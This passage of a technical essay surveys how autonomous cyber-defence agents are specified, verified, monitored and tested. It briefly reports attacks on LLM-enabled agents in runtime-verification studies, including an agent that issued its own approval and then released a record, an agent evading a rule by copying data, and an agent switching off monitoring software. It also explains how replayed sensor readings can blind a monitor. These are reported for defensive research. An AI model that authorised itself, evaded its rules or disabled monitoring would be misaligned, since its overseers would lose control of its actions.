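A hospital illustrates the political part of the problem. Suppose an intruder reaches the server that holds patient records. If the agent isolates the server, doctors can't see allergies and prescriptions until someone reconnects it, which puts current patients at risk. If the agent waits, the intruder may copy the records of everyone the hospital has ever treated. A formula can express either choice, or a threshold for switching between them. But setting the threshold means deciding who bears the risk, and a security engineer rarely has the authority to decide that for a hospital.

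Two years earlier, Oesch, Austria and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had raised a related difficulty in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024). They contrast network defence with piloting a drone, where the goal is to get from one point to another without hitting anything. They argue that cybersecurity is many games, which change while the agent plays them. Companies rank confidentiality, integrity and availability differently, and the rankings can change. They suggest giving each agent only one stage of defence, or one function within a stage. That would shorten each specification, but someone would have to check that an agent that isolates machines and an agent that restores them don't work against each other.

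The word "all" makes the maxim too broad. Nobody in the hospital benefits when a server hands out private memory to strangers, so a rule against it raises no political dispute. Part of Chismon's objection also doesn't apply to hard constraints in general, because a checker can tell whether a rule has been broken without knowing whether the defence as a whole succeeded. His argument is strongest against objective functions and rules that allow one group's work to be interrupted for the sake of another's. The NCSC itself is going ahead while the politics remain unsettled. According to Martin, it is building Cyber Shield, a system meant to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

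### A formula for resilience

One constructive answer is to let each organisation fill in its own priorities in a common formula. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, define the loss of resilience over a period as

ΔR = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ nⱼ · cost(i, j),

where i runs over the defender's goals, such as confidentiality and availability, and j over the critical servers. The number nⱼ counts the steps in the period on which the attacker disrupted server j, cost(i, j) is the damage each disruption does to goal i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The period matters too. A total for the whole attack hides whether the network recovered, and a single step is too noisy, so they settled on a tenth of the episode.

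Their example is a payroll system with an authentication server, a database and a web server, where staff enter their hours and fetch payslips. Suppose its owner cares about two goals and sets these costs per disruption:

| Server | Cost to confidentiality | Cost to availability |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | 6 | 8 |
| Database | 10 | 4 |
| Web | 0 | 10 |

Over ten steps, defender X lets the attacker disrupt the database three times, and defender Y lets it disrupt the web server five times. X loses 30 points of confidentiality and 12 of availability, while Y loses only availability, 50 points of it. With 70 per cent of the weight on confidentiality, X's loss is 24.6 and Y's is 15, so Y is better. With 70 per cent on availability, X's loss is 17.4 and Y's is 35, so X is better. The two losses are equal when confidentiality has about 56 per cent of the weight. An owner who doesn't know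 whether confidentiality should have more or less weight than that can ask the board.

Cadet and colleagues trained defenders in CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, and found them significantly more resilient than hand-written ones across many attacks and network layouts. Deploying decoys in advance and promptly restoring compromised machines made the most difference.

The formula has two gaps that an owner would need to know about. First, it counts only disruption by the attacker, so a defender that unplugged all three servers would lose nothing, even though staff would go unpaid. The agents' training reward, however, does subtract points for restoring a machine. Second, the formula ignores the date, so an outage an hour before the payroll deadline counts the same as one on a quiet Sunday.

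Comparisons between networks also need care. To make scores comparable, Cadet and colleagues divide the loss by a maximum, which they calculate using the costliest server for each goal separately. In the payroll example that maximum is 100 points over ten steps. But the attacker can disrupt only one server per step, so with equal weights the largest loss it can cause is 70 points, by hitting either the database or the authentication server every time. A total defeat therefore scores 0.7 in this network, but would score 1 in a network where the same server was the costliest for both goals.

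### From playbooks and policies to rules

Many organisations have already written down some of these decisions in response playbooks, which tell staff what to do about a given kind of attack. A playbook might tell them to save a copy of the disk, isolate the machine, restore it and reconnect it. A team at Carnegie Mellon University wants to formally specify such playbooks and build tools that verify them. According to its project page on SoS-VO, a website for security research, the team's long-term aim is to use reinforcement learning to generate playbooks during an attack, with proofs that the recommended actions are safe.

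This approach is attractive because managers can debate a playbook before an incident, and a tool can then check every branch. Suppose the playbook says to isolate an ordinary machine infected with ransomware, but to ask the duty manager first if the machine is critical. A solver can list the situations that no instruction covers, such as when the machine is critical and the duty manager doesn't answer. So far this is more a plan than a result. The project page reports no verified playbook, though it does report progress on other work, including a defence against floods of junk traffic that recognises over 95 per cent of attack flows with under 4 per cent false alarms.

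Translation of written policy has progressed further in fields other than network defence. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, split each clause of a policy into up to three parts: where something may happen, its order and timing, and the content of any text involved. In one of their cases, an agent planning medical evacuations obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft over. Each request is allowable by itself, but a free-text note in the amended list mentions ammunition, and an aircraft carrying ammunition may not fly under the marking. A checker has to combine all three parts to refuse the last step.

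The same split would suit a hospital policy that says "clinical servers may be isolated only within 30 minutes of the duty manager's approval, and not while a ward reports that it depends on them". A map of the network says which servers are clinical. The time limit becomes

isolate(h) → the duty manager approved isolating h at some point in the last 30 minutes,

and software has to read the wards' messages for the rest. Because reading messages is guesswork, the checker has four verdicts instead of two: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. The operator chooses whether a presumed violation blocks the action or goes to a person.

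Kekatos and colleagues tested the approach on medical evacuation and military supply, with nine attacks in each. When the checker enforced only one part of each rule, at least 78 per cent of the attacks succeeded. With the best pair of parts, a third succeeded. When it enforced all three parts and also blocked presumed violations, no attacks succeeded and no harmless runs were blocked. The result held in 400 randomised scenarios for each field. In a separate simulation, a planner that was not given the rules broke them in 77 per cent of 400 missions. With the checker, it never broke them and still delivered the patient's record in 85 per cent of missions. In the other 60, it could not reach any facility that the rules allowed.

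These figures somewhat overstate how good the translation is, as the paper acknowledges, because the same people wrote the rules and the attacks. They also found a mismatch between two checks. The check on opening a data channel looked for an approval filed under the destination's domain, while the check on sending a record looked for one filed under the partner's name. The hand-written tests didn't expose the mismatch because the attack in them had no approval of either kind. When randomly generated tests included properly approved requests, the checker refused all 33. The same problem would arise on a hospital network if a manager approved isolating "the pharmacy server" but the checker required an approval for its network address.

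Errors in time limits can be even harder to notice. Isolating a machine may cut its connections, change its status and open a ticket in a single action. If a monitor records these as three successive events, it stretches every time window in its rules without producing an error message.

Readers of a finished rule may not notice such faults. This is also a weakness of VeriGuard, where a language model drafts the formal conditions and the user has to confirm them. A solver can make that easier by generating example situations from the rule, such as one in which the rule lets the agent isolate the pharmacy server and one in which it doesn't. A ward manager who can't read the formula can still say whether those results are right.

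### Rules that are trivial, incomplete or contradictory

An agent that isolates every machine keeps intruders away from the data, and most designers see this coming and add a rule about availability. That rule may be easy to satisfy as well. In the five-host network, the defender could keep every rule, including the minimum of three active hosts, while the database stayed isolated for good. The organisation would then have no database. (Lowering the minimum to two hosts made the same network look more defensible still.)

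Suppose the designer adds a rule that the defender may never isolate the database. The defender can now isolate the backup server permanently and fix any host the attacker destroys. This meets the specification, because the database and the backup are never both bad and three hosts stay active, but it lets the attacker stay in the database indefinitely. To prevent this, the designer has to forbid isolating the backup too, or require the database to be clean again within a deadline. The designer then has to run the algorithm again to check whether any defence still exists.

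An engineer can catch the crudest cases by giving a tool some deliberately useless defenders, such as one that isolates everything and one that does nothing, and having it check whether they satisfy the specification. If any of them passes, the rules are too weak. Only a person who knows what the database is for would object to the subtler defence.

Omissions are harder to detect. Suppose the rules let the agent isolate any workstation without asking, and one workstation on a ward controls the infusion pumps. The model records whether each host is clean, compromised or isolated, but not what the host does for patients. A solver can't find the missing exception for that workstation because it can only find gaps that involve facts in the model, such as the duty manager not answering.

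Systematic testing does catch one kind of omission, where a rule is correct but isn't applied to every operation that could break it. Kekatos and colleagues had a correct rule about where a patient's record may go, but three of the five operations that could put a record somewhere bypassed it, so an agent could evade the rule by copying a record instead of sending it. Likewise, a rule against isolating the database during a backup does little good if the checker examines only the "isolate" command and the agent can also switch off the database's network port. Kekatos and colleagues' remedy was a test that tries every operation capable of the forbidden effect and checks that each one is refused. They conclude that complete enforcement depends on the agent's set of tools, and that writing the rules carefully cannot replace this test.

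Tools are better at finding contradictions than other errors in a specification, provided the engineer runs the right tool. In the four-machine network, suppose one rule says that the defender must reset m2 on its next move whenever the attacker takes it, and another says that the defender may not reset m2 during a backup. An SMT solver that looks for any run in which both rules hold will easily find one in which the attacker leaves m2 alone, and so miss the conflict. The algorithm for safety games checks whether the defender can obey both rules whatever the attacker does, and it finds that the attacker can force a violation by waiting for a backup and then taking m2. The algorithm can't settle which rule should give way, because that is a choice between a spoiled backup and a greater risk to the machine behind m2.

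### Who may authorise an action

The set of permitted actions is a grant of authority as well as a technical list. The NCSC treats it in much this way in its interim guidance for organisations that run autonomous AI agents of any kind, published in August 2026. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations should document what is inside and outside an agent's scope, including "red lines" it must not cross. They should also state what the agent is to achieve, which actions it may take and when it must stop and ask. Together, these cover in plain English most of what a specification contains, apart from the models of the network and the attacker.

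The NCSC warns in its guidance that agents may take instructions literally or in unexpected ways, and that during a long task an important constraint can drop out of the text available to the model. An agent told to speed up a slow server, for example, might take that as permission to switch off the server's monitoring software. The NCSC therefore wants technical controls to back up the prompt, and mentions "deterministic provers" among the options for higher risks. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that each agent should have its own identity, short-lived credentials limited to its task, and named people responsible for it. Credentials are a crude specification, but an agent without the firewall's password can't change the firewall, even if the rules are badly written.

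For a network defender, the main questions are whose system an action affects, whether anyone can undo it, and who has approved it. A hospital might answer them like this:

| Action | Whose system | Can someone undo it? | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor a machine more closely | The hospital's | Yes | The agent decides |
| Isolate an office laptop | The hospital's | Yes | The agent decides and tells the user |
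| Restore a machine from a clean copy | The hospital's | Only if the agent first saved the disk | The agent decides, after saving the disk |
| Isolate the patient-record server | The hospital's | The connection, but not a missed allergy | The duty manager approves |
| Block a supplier's address | The hospital's firewall, the supplier's traffic | Yes, apart from lost orders | The agent decides, for one hour |
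| Delete stolen files from the attacker's server | Someone else's | No | Never |

The last two rows involve outsiders. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper, points out that automatic blocking, rerouting or deception can have effects in other countries, while the rules on state responsibility assume that a person intended the action. An organisation can't give its agent authority that the organisation doesn't have, so a careful specification has to record who owns each system. The networks in the earlier sections don't record ownership.

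Official advice emphasises reversibility. Chismon's post lists five factors for judging the risk of automating an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC and partner agencies, 2026) is joint guidance from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It ranks resilience and reversibility above efficiency gains for the time being, according to Information Security Buzz, and keeps human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. But "reversible" is ambiguous, since a technician can undo the isolation of the hospital's record server in a second but can't undo its effect on a patient.

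Requiring human approval can weaken the defence, and a safety game can calculate the effect. In the four-machine network, the defender must reset m1 as soon as the attacker holds it. If a manager has to approve each reset after seeing the alert, and the answer takes one turn, the attacker uses that turn to take the target. The defender then always loses a network it could always have held. Chismon's demand that a person weigh each action would have this effect wherever the attacker moves faster than the manager. The alternative is standing approval, in which the manager decides beforehand that the agent may reset m1 whenever an alert appears, and is accountable for that rule instead of for each reset. Whether a board would accept this after an incident is a political matter.

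The specification must also say who can give approval. In an early version of Kekatos and colleagues' system, the agent could use the tools that grant approval, so it authorised itself to release a record and then released it. The checker now records who issued each approval and ignores any from the agent.

### Several teams, one network

An experiment could narrow the disagreement. Several teams would each write a specification for the same network, with the same policy documents and equal time with the people who run it, but without seeing one another's work. Because the specifications are formal, software can compare them. With a digit added for backups, the four-machine network has 32 states and four defensive actions, so two teams can disagree about whether an action is permitted in at most 128 cases. On a larger network, an SMT solver can search for a state in which one specification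 permits an action and another forbids it. The experimenters could also derive a defender from each specification and verify it against all the other teams' rules.

They would then present each difference to the hospital's managers as a concrete situation. If a team sees the example and says it made a mistake, the problem lies in how the specification was written, and better tools and more examples should reduce it. If the head of security and the head of nursing still want different things in the same case, the specification can't be correct for both of them, and somebody with authority over both has to choose before an agent can act. The advocates of formal specification expect most differences to be mistakes. If Chismon is right, a good share would remain after the mistakes were corrected, especially for actions that interrupt other people's work. Neither the resilience formula nor the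 translated policies have been tested this way. Cadet and colleagues leave the weights to the operator, and Kekatos and colleagues wrote their rules as a single team.

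## Do the models of the network and the attacker match reality?

Even if the hospital's managers agree on every rule, a proof that the defender keeps those rules covers only the network and the attacker in the model. Bridge engineers also work from models, but an attacker, unlike the wind, searches for what the model leaves out.

Researchers accept this but disagree about how much a proof is worth. Those who derive or verify defenders argue that a proof rules out every attack inside the model at once, and that people can use a written model to see where to look next. Those who judge defenders by trials expect attackers to target whatever the model omits. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) rejects the assumption of a perfect model as unrealistic, because attackers and defenders often start out wrong about the infrastructure and each other.

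### What the defender cannot see

Hsain and Almuhammadi's defender sees the status of every host. A real defender sees only alerts and has to act on probabilities, as in the four-machine network, where one alert raised the belief that the attacker holds m1 from 5 to about 30 per cent. But the attacker keeps moving between alerts, so a full update has two steps:

new belief in j ∝ P(alert | j) × Σᵢ (old belief in i) × T(i, a, j).

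The sum moves the old belief forward in time, and the first factor corrects it with the new evidence. Suppose the attacker takes a clean m1 with probability 0.2 per step, and the defender waits. The belief first rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Then a second alert arrives from the same sensor, with its 80 per cent detection rate and 10 per cent false-alarm rate:

0.44 × 0.8 ÷ (0.44 × 0.8 + 0.56 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86.

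If the sensor had stayed quiet, the belief would have fallen to 15 per cent. These figures all depend on the model. If a new backup program has raised the false-alarm rate to 40 per cent, the correct belief after the second alert is 61 per cent. A defender that still assumes a 10 per cent rate will reset too many healthy machines.

The calculation also grows rapidly with the size of the network, because n machines have 2ⁿ combinations of clean and compromised. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes it manageable with three techniques. A particle filter replaces the exact belief with a sample of guesses about the whole network, drawn in proportion to how well each explains the latest alerts. Aggregation then groups similar states, for example by recording only whether each zone contains a compromised machine, and rounds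 beliefs to a coarse grid. Solving this smaller problem in advance gives a base policy. Finally, rollout improves the policy during use. Before each move, the defender simulates its options several steps ahead and picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

They tried this on eight virtual servers running real software with known flaws. At each 30-second step, the defender could restart any server from a clean image, and it was penalised for unnecessary restarts and for leaving intrusions alone. To learn how many alerts to expect, they logged 24,386 steps, or more than eight days. In one test, they started extra background programs partway through, which changed the pattern of alerts.

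| Method | Cost, steady conditions | Cost, changed alerts | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation and rollout | 20.1 | 20.9 | 19 seconds |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 19.7 | 49.7 | Over 30 minutes |
| Restart every fifth step | 168.1 | 168.1 | Does not adapt |

The learned policy did as well under steady conditions, though its results varied far more. On CAGE Challenge 2, which has over 10⁴⁷ states, the method matched the best known defenders. After the decoys stopped working mid-episode, it lost about a third less than the leading trained agent.

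The 19 seconds cover only computing new choices from an updated model. Somebody still has to notice that the alerts have changed and measure the new pattern. Hammar and colleagues prove a bound on the error in their estimate of the lowest achievable cost, but the bound applies to average cost within the model, not to any single bad event. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

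A defender can try to learn the model as it operates. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) have the defender update its guess by Bayes' rule, even when the true model is not among the candidates. They prove that the guesses converge to the best-fitting candidate, but that candidate can still be inaccurate. For example, if every candidate assumes a constant attack rate and the real attacker alternates between quiet and busy weeks, the defender may settle on an average rate that is wrong every week.

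### Why a guarantee for full observation may not carry over

When the two sides in the four-machine network take turns, the defender must at once reset whichever middle machine the attacker takes. Now switch off the sensors and let the attacker take one of the two. The defender can reset only one machine, and no choice is right in both cases. An attacker who knows how the defender chooses will take the other machine, and even against a coin toss it has an even chance of reaching a target. The starting position was winning for a defender who could see, and without sensors it is lost. (The earlier policy of resetting the machines in turn needed no sensors, but it relied on a reset defeating an attack made in the same step.)

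The five-host certificate applies better to real networks because the defender can isolate the database and repair destroyed hosts without knowing which hosts are compromised, and destroyed hosts are easy to detect. A strategy that uses only what real sensors report keeps its guarantee, so an engineer has good reason to look for one before trying a strategy based on beliefs about which hosts are compromised.

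Shortcuts for handling beliefs add their own assumptions. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) keeps one probability per component for the state of the network and six more for that component's recovery, so ten components need only 70 numbers. This works if each component recovers independently, but it would mislead a defender whose database cannot recover until the login server does.

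### From the simulator to the network

Trained defenders face a form of the same problem, because they learn in a simulator and then have to work on a real network. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, divides the mismatch into two gaps. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap arises when designers turn the activity of those machines and people into the observations, actions, time steps and rewards that the agent learns from, so it would remain even if the simulator copied the network perfectly.

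Some simulators give the agent unrealistic "magic" observations by reporting directly that a host is compromised, which no monitoring tool can do reliably. Many also make the attacker, users and defender take turns, and give every action the same duration. Fixed-length episodes are another problem, because an intruder may break in months before acting, and an agent cannot learn about consequences that arrive after the episode ends.

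Hicks and colleagues, who train agents by reward, advise designers to begin by writing down the network, the assets to protect, the assumptions about the attacker and the areas of uncertainty. These make up much of a formal specification, so researchers who train by reward and those who use formal methods agree more on this point than their arguments about proof suggest.

There is little evidence yet on how well agents transfer. The UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, moved an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and hardware with some success, but only after significant engineering effort. Du and Kiekintveld (below) cite an early test of CybORG in which policies from the simulator succeeded 66 per cent of the time on the matching emulator. Defenders built on language models need no simulator for training, but they are also deployed in environments other than the ones they were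 tested in. *ARENA* (2026) points out that the same attack leaves different records on Windows and Linux, or in different brands of log software, and proposes a way to measure how much performance drops as a result.

Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, train the defender on a running network instead of a simulator. Their testbed has eight hosts with real services and flaws, plus scripted users who browse, log in and copy files. Every five seconds the defender sees alert counts and a few other signals from each host, and can isolate a host, reboot it, log it more closely, plant a decoy or wait. One scripted attacker retreats from anything suspicious, while the other continues if the potential gain is large enough.

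An episode takes about eight minutes, so the eight copies of the network can supply at most about 4,100 episodes in the three days allowed for training. That is too few for ordinary trial and error, so the agent uses the episodes to fit a predictive model of the network and practises mostly inside that model. The model has separate parts for the effects of the agent's actions, the behaviour of users and the behaviour of the attacker. This makes the agent less likely to attribute a burst of alerts from a busy administrator to its own last action.

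| Defender | Loss, cautious attacker | Loss, bold attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| The same, without a separate part for users | 62 | 48 |
| The same, also without a model of the attacker | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow, a standard learning method | 102 | 76 |
| Hand-written rules | 138 | 88 |
| No defence | 178 | 285 |

Learning on real software exposes an agent to delays and failures that nobody thought to simulate. But the attackers are still scripts, and the agent was trained and tested against the same two. During training it also learned from a log of the attacker's true actions, which a live intrusion would not provide. Du and Kiekintveld acknowledge that their model wrongly treats users as unaffected by the defender, since isolating a host cuts off its users. They leave production networks to future work.

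### New networks and new attackers

A defender can fail after a change that a person would consider unimportant. In *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025) took a leading CAGE Challenge 2 agent from Cardiff University and shuffled the order in which it received information about the hosts, without changing the network.

| Defender | Attacker | Score, usual order | Score, shuffled |
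|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff agent | Takes the direct path | −13.2 | −699.1 |
| Cardiff agent | Explores each subnet | −16.3 | −520.5 |
| Graph-based agent | Takes the direct path | −41.8 | −41.8 |
| Graph-based agent | Explores each subnet | −20.5 | −20.5 |

The Cardiff agent had learned machines' positions in a list instead of their roles. Ramamurthy and Dhir's own agent reads the network as a graph of hosts and links, so the order of the machines makes no difference, but on the familiar network it loses three times as many points to the direct attacker as the Cardiff agent does. Their better versions kept up with the Cardiff agent when trained on up to 128 layouts but did worse when trained on more. An earlier version also coped when the network changed mid-episode, though the network changed only to layouts the agent had seen in training.

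Other graph-based work has produced similar results. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) used copies of a single agent to defend network segments of different sizes and shapes without retraining. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports successful defence of unseen networks against attackers with new behaviour. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), adjusting the agent's choices during use to reflect the operator's priorities worked on networks of 16 to 61 hosts, while building the same priorities into the training reward failed on the larger ones.

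The evidence is mixed on how well defenders handle attackers they weren't trained against. Ramamurthy and Dhir trained a defender against only the direct attacker, and it scored −20.8 against the exploring one. When McFadden and colleagues made a similar switch in MiniCAGE, the score fell to −104.1. The difference may be due to the graph or to the corrections in MiniCAGE. Good scores can also be the result of a poor attacker. On a network of 1,000 hosts, Ramamurthy and Dhir's defender lost only 2.4 points to the exploring attacker, which they take as a sign that good attackers are hard to design for large networks.

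Training new attackers against the finished defender is a harder test. In the work that Frazer-Nash described, it made one defender less exploitable, but each round takes a long time. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the rounds with extra rewards designed not to change which strategy is best. It also has several learning methods compete to find each reply, since one may discover an attack that another misses. *CyGym* (2025) covers games in which players can act on any subset of the devices at once. With 20 devices there are over a million subsets, so its method searches only the most promising ones and may miss a damaging attack.

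A designer who can prove things about an agent can also assume a stronger attacker than expected, because a certificate against the stronger attacker covers the weaker one. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) studies what a defender loses by overestimating its opponent. For example, the policy of resetting m1 and m2 in turn resets them needlessly whenever nobody is attacking. Even with a stronger assumed attacker, the certificate covers only the moves that the model contains.

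### Checking the assumptions while the defender runs

If the assumptions may fail, an operator can monitor them while a complex, unproven controller runs, and switch to a simpler, trusted one if they do fail. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture and have used it widely in aircraft.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2025) built such a monitor for CAGE Challenge 2. They ran their agent for 10,000 episodes against each of the two standard attackers and recorded every transition (the state, the agent's action and the next state). In use, the monitor looks up each new transition in this record and raises an alarm if the transition is missing or rarer than a threshold.

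The threshold was hard to set. At zero, only unseen transitions counted, and the monitor flagged 15 of 1,000 ordinary episodes with the exploring attacker and 1 of 1,000 with the direct attacker. At one in 100,000, it flagged all 1,000 episodes with the exploring attacker and 782 with the direct attacker. The researchers kept the threshold at zero.

Samaddar and colleagues then had the attacker switch from exploring to the direct path mid-episode. The monitor raised an alarm on the next step. The agent restored the affected machine to a known safe state and changed to the policy it had learned for the direct attacker, after which the unfamiliar transitions stopped. When the agent changed policy without restoring the machine first, the network drifted into further unfamiliar states. When the agent had no policy for the new attacker, the monitor still detected the switch but kept raising alarms.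 They want a human expert to take over in such cases. They tested all of this only in a simulator.

A monitor that checks transitions one at a time can miss an attacker who takes familiar actions in new proportions. The modified attacker that raised KEEP's losses sixfold did this. To catch it, a monitor would probably have to compare frequencies over many steps, which gives the attacker more time to act before being detected.

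An attacker may also tamper with the evidence. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), on controllers for mobile phone networks, constructs two sequences of events that produce identical measurements. A monitor that relies only on those measurements cannot tell the two sequences apart, so it cannot determine when to switch. An intruder who silences the sensor on m1 and replays its old readings creates the same situation. The remedy is a second source of evidence outside the intruder's reach, such as traffic counts from a switch.

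The alarm must also come while the fallback can still work. Once the attacker holds both m1 and m2, no fallback can save both targets. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), written about robots, therefore asks designers to give each monitored assumption a signal, a threshold, a response with a deadline and a responsible person. For networks like those in the earlier sections, the list might begin like this:

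| Assumption | Signal | Sign of failure | Response and deadline | Who confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An isolated host cannot communicate | Traffic counts at the switch | Any packet from an isolated host | Shut its port within a second | Network engineer |
| The attacker destroys at most two hosts | Status messages from each host | A third host destroyed | Use the shield computed without this limit, from the next move | Head of security |
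| One clean host in ten raises a false alarm | Alerts from freshly restored hosts | A much higher rate over a day | Measure again and update the beliefs within an hour | Security analyst |

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, give such lists a legal use. They borrow the "operational design domain" from self-driving car regulation, where it defines the conditions in which a car may drive itself. Their version authorises a defensive agent only where people can interrupt its actions, recover from them and reconstruct them from evidence.

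### Stated and unstated assumptions

Advocates of formal models conclude that an imperfect model is still worth writing down. Each row of the table exists because somebody stated an assumption, and an engineer can monitor a stated assumption or relax it, as Hsain and Almuhammadi did when they dropped the limit on destroy actions.

A test suite also makes assumptions, but they may be hidden in its code, and nobody can relax them until someone finds them. Rice and colleagues found one behind the discarded orders in CAGE Challenge 4. The documented observations do not show when an agent is busy, but both reference defenders use their own code to read this from the simulator. With that check switched off, KEEP lost about 100 more points per episode and H-MARL Expert lost 146 more, almost entirely through penalties for orders that were never carried out. Someone who built a new defender from the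 documentation could have scored below both and blamed the defender's strategy.

Supporters of trials can answer that the audit did find the flaw, and that formal models also contain unstated assumptions. The five-host game makes the attacker's limit explicit, but it has no state for a half-isolated host, so it implicitly assumes that isolation works immediately. Any list of states and moves implies that nothing else can happen. On Du and Kiekintveld's testbed, a reboot took two to six seconds, sometimes longer than the gap between decisions, and the agent had to cope with that delay whether or not anyone had anticipated it.

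The value of a proof therefore depends on how real attacks succeed. Monitoring and wider models will catch a growing share of attacks if most of them break a written assumption, but realistic trials and live training are the better investment if most use something nobody listed. ARIA's red-teaming of proved components should give some figures on this for single programs, because each break can be compared with a published specification. Operators could sort their own past incidents on whole networks in the same way, if they wrote down their assumptions before the attack.

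## How large a network or program can be proved or synthesised?

Even with a correct specification and accurate models, the computation may never finish. Critics of formal methods say that the published guarantees cover toy networks, such as one with five hosts, while a real company has thousands. Molina-Markham and colleagues, for instance, consider it intractable even to describe a realistic network in a formal planning language. Supporters answer that engineers can prove things about a system without listing all its states, and that AI now writes proofs that used to take years. In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA concedes part of the criticism. It describes the work ahead as a move away from "toy examples and isolated lemmas", and accepts that some systems have too many states for techniques designed around small, hand-written programs.

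### What each extra host costs

Each host in the five-host game has one of five statuses. The turn, the record of the rules and the count of destroy actions together have 48 combinations, so a network of n hosts under the same rules has 48 × 5ⁿ positions. The defender has five actions per host and the attacker three, so a position has 4n moves on average. The last column of the table below assumes a computer that examines a billion moves per second.

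| Hosts | Positions | Moves | Time to examine every move once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150,000 | 3 million | 0.003 seconds |
| 10 | 469 million | 19 billion | 19 seconds |
| 15 | 1.5 trillion | 88 trillion | 1 day |
| 20 | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | 12 years |

Storing one bit for each position of the 20-host game would take about 570 terabytes. A more detailed model reaches such sizes with fewer hosts, as CAGE Challenge 2 does with only 13.

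### Linear, doubly exponential and undecidable

Four results from complexity theory describe how the work grows in the worst case. Three of them concern alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) and its extension ATL\*, which have an operator for what a group of players can enforce. The formula ⟨⟨defenders⟩⟩ G safe means that the defenders have a joint strategy that keeps the network safe whatever anyone else does. In plain ATL, each use of the operator governs a single "always" (G) or "eventually" (F). ATL\* allows these to be nested in any way, as in ⟨⟨defenders⟩⟩ G (down → F up).

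| Problem | Worst case | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a safety game | Linear in positions plus moves | A graph twice as large takes about twice as long |
| Check an ATL formula | Proportional to moves times the length of the formula | A graph or a formula twice as large takes about twice as long |
| Synthesise from linear temporal logic, or check an ATL\* formula | Doubly exponential | A slightly longer formula can put the answer out of reach |
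| Check ATL\* when players see only part of the state but remember everything | Undecidable | No program can answer every case |

The first two results are less favourable than they sound, because the graph grows at least fivefold with each added host. Doubly exponential growth is far worse, since 2^(2ⁿ) is 256 at n = 3, 65,536 at n = 4, about 4 billion at n = 5 and more than 10¹⁹ at n = 6. Here n is the length of the formula, so a short specification may still be manageable on a fairly large network.

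Hidden information also makes the problem larger. A single defender who cannot see the state can track every state the network might be in, then play a game over those sets. The four-machine network has 16 states but 65,535 non-empty sets of states. Two defenders with different sensors have a harder problem because each must also reason about what the other knows, and the question becomes undecidable for such teams.

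### Two defenders, five servers and a budget

*ATL\*AS*, from October 2025, shows what a current tool can handle. To check a formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ on attacks of fixed length, it combines the network with an automaton for ψ, as Kulkarni and Fu do, then solves a safety game in which a position is unsafe if the attack has ended with ψ still false.

In its five-server example, a state includes the attacker's location and its access level on each server, which servers it has scanned or disabled, six warning flags per server, and how suspicious each defender is of each server. These variables allow about 8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, not counting the budget and the clock. The largest models in the test had over a million states, so they must omit or never reach nearly all of these combinations. The tool checked these models in under an hour on a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

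It also searched for the smallest shared budget that would let the defenders leave nothing compromised after ten steps. That budget depended on how the defenders turned warning flags into suspicion. They needed 10 units if they scaled their suspicion to the overall danger, 12 if one critical flag raised it to the maximum, and 14 with either of two other methods.

These budgets are probably too low for real defenders, who see only alerts. The problem is undecidable under that restriction, so the model assumes that defenders see everything and uses their suspicion levels only to limit which actions they may take. A defender who sees everything can imitate one who sees less, so the one who sees less needs at least as large a budget.

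The formula, which has the form FG ¬compromised ("eventually always not compromised"), is also weaker than it looks. On a finite run, it requires only that the server is clean at the end. It still holds if an attacker copies the data at step four and loses access at step eight, although this example is about confidentiality. The formula as printed also appears to name one server, while the text describes the result as covering all of them.

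On a simpler test problem, the tool handled over three million states in less than an hour and a half, and its running time grew roughly with the square of the number of states. Formula length limited the tool more than model size did. With a model of only about 1,000 states, it could handle 18 nested conditions, but at 19 none of the three programs it uses to build automata could finish. Attacks without a fixed end often took several orders of magnitude longer to check.

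### Ways to avoid listing every position

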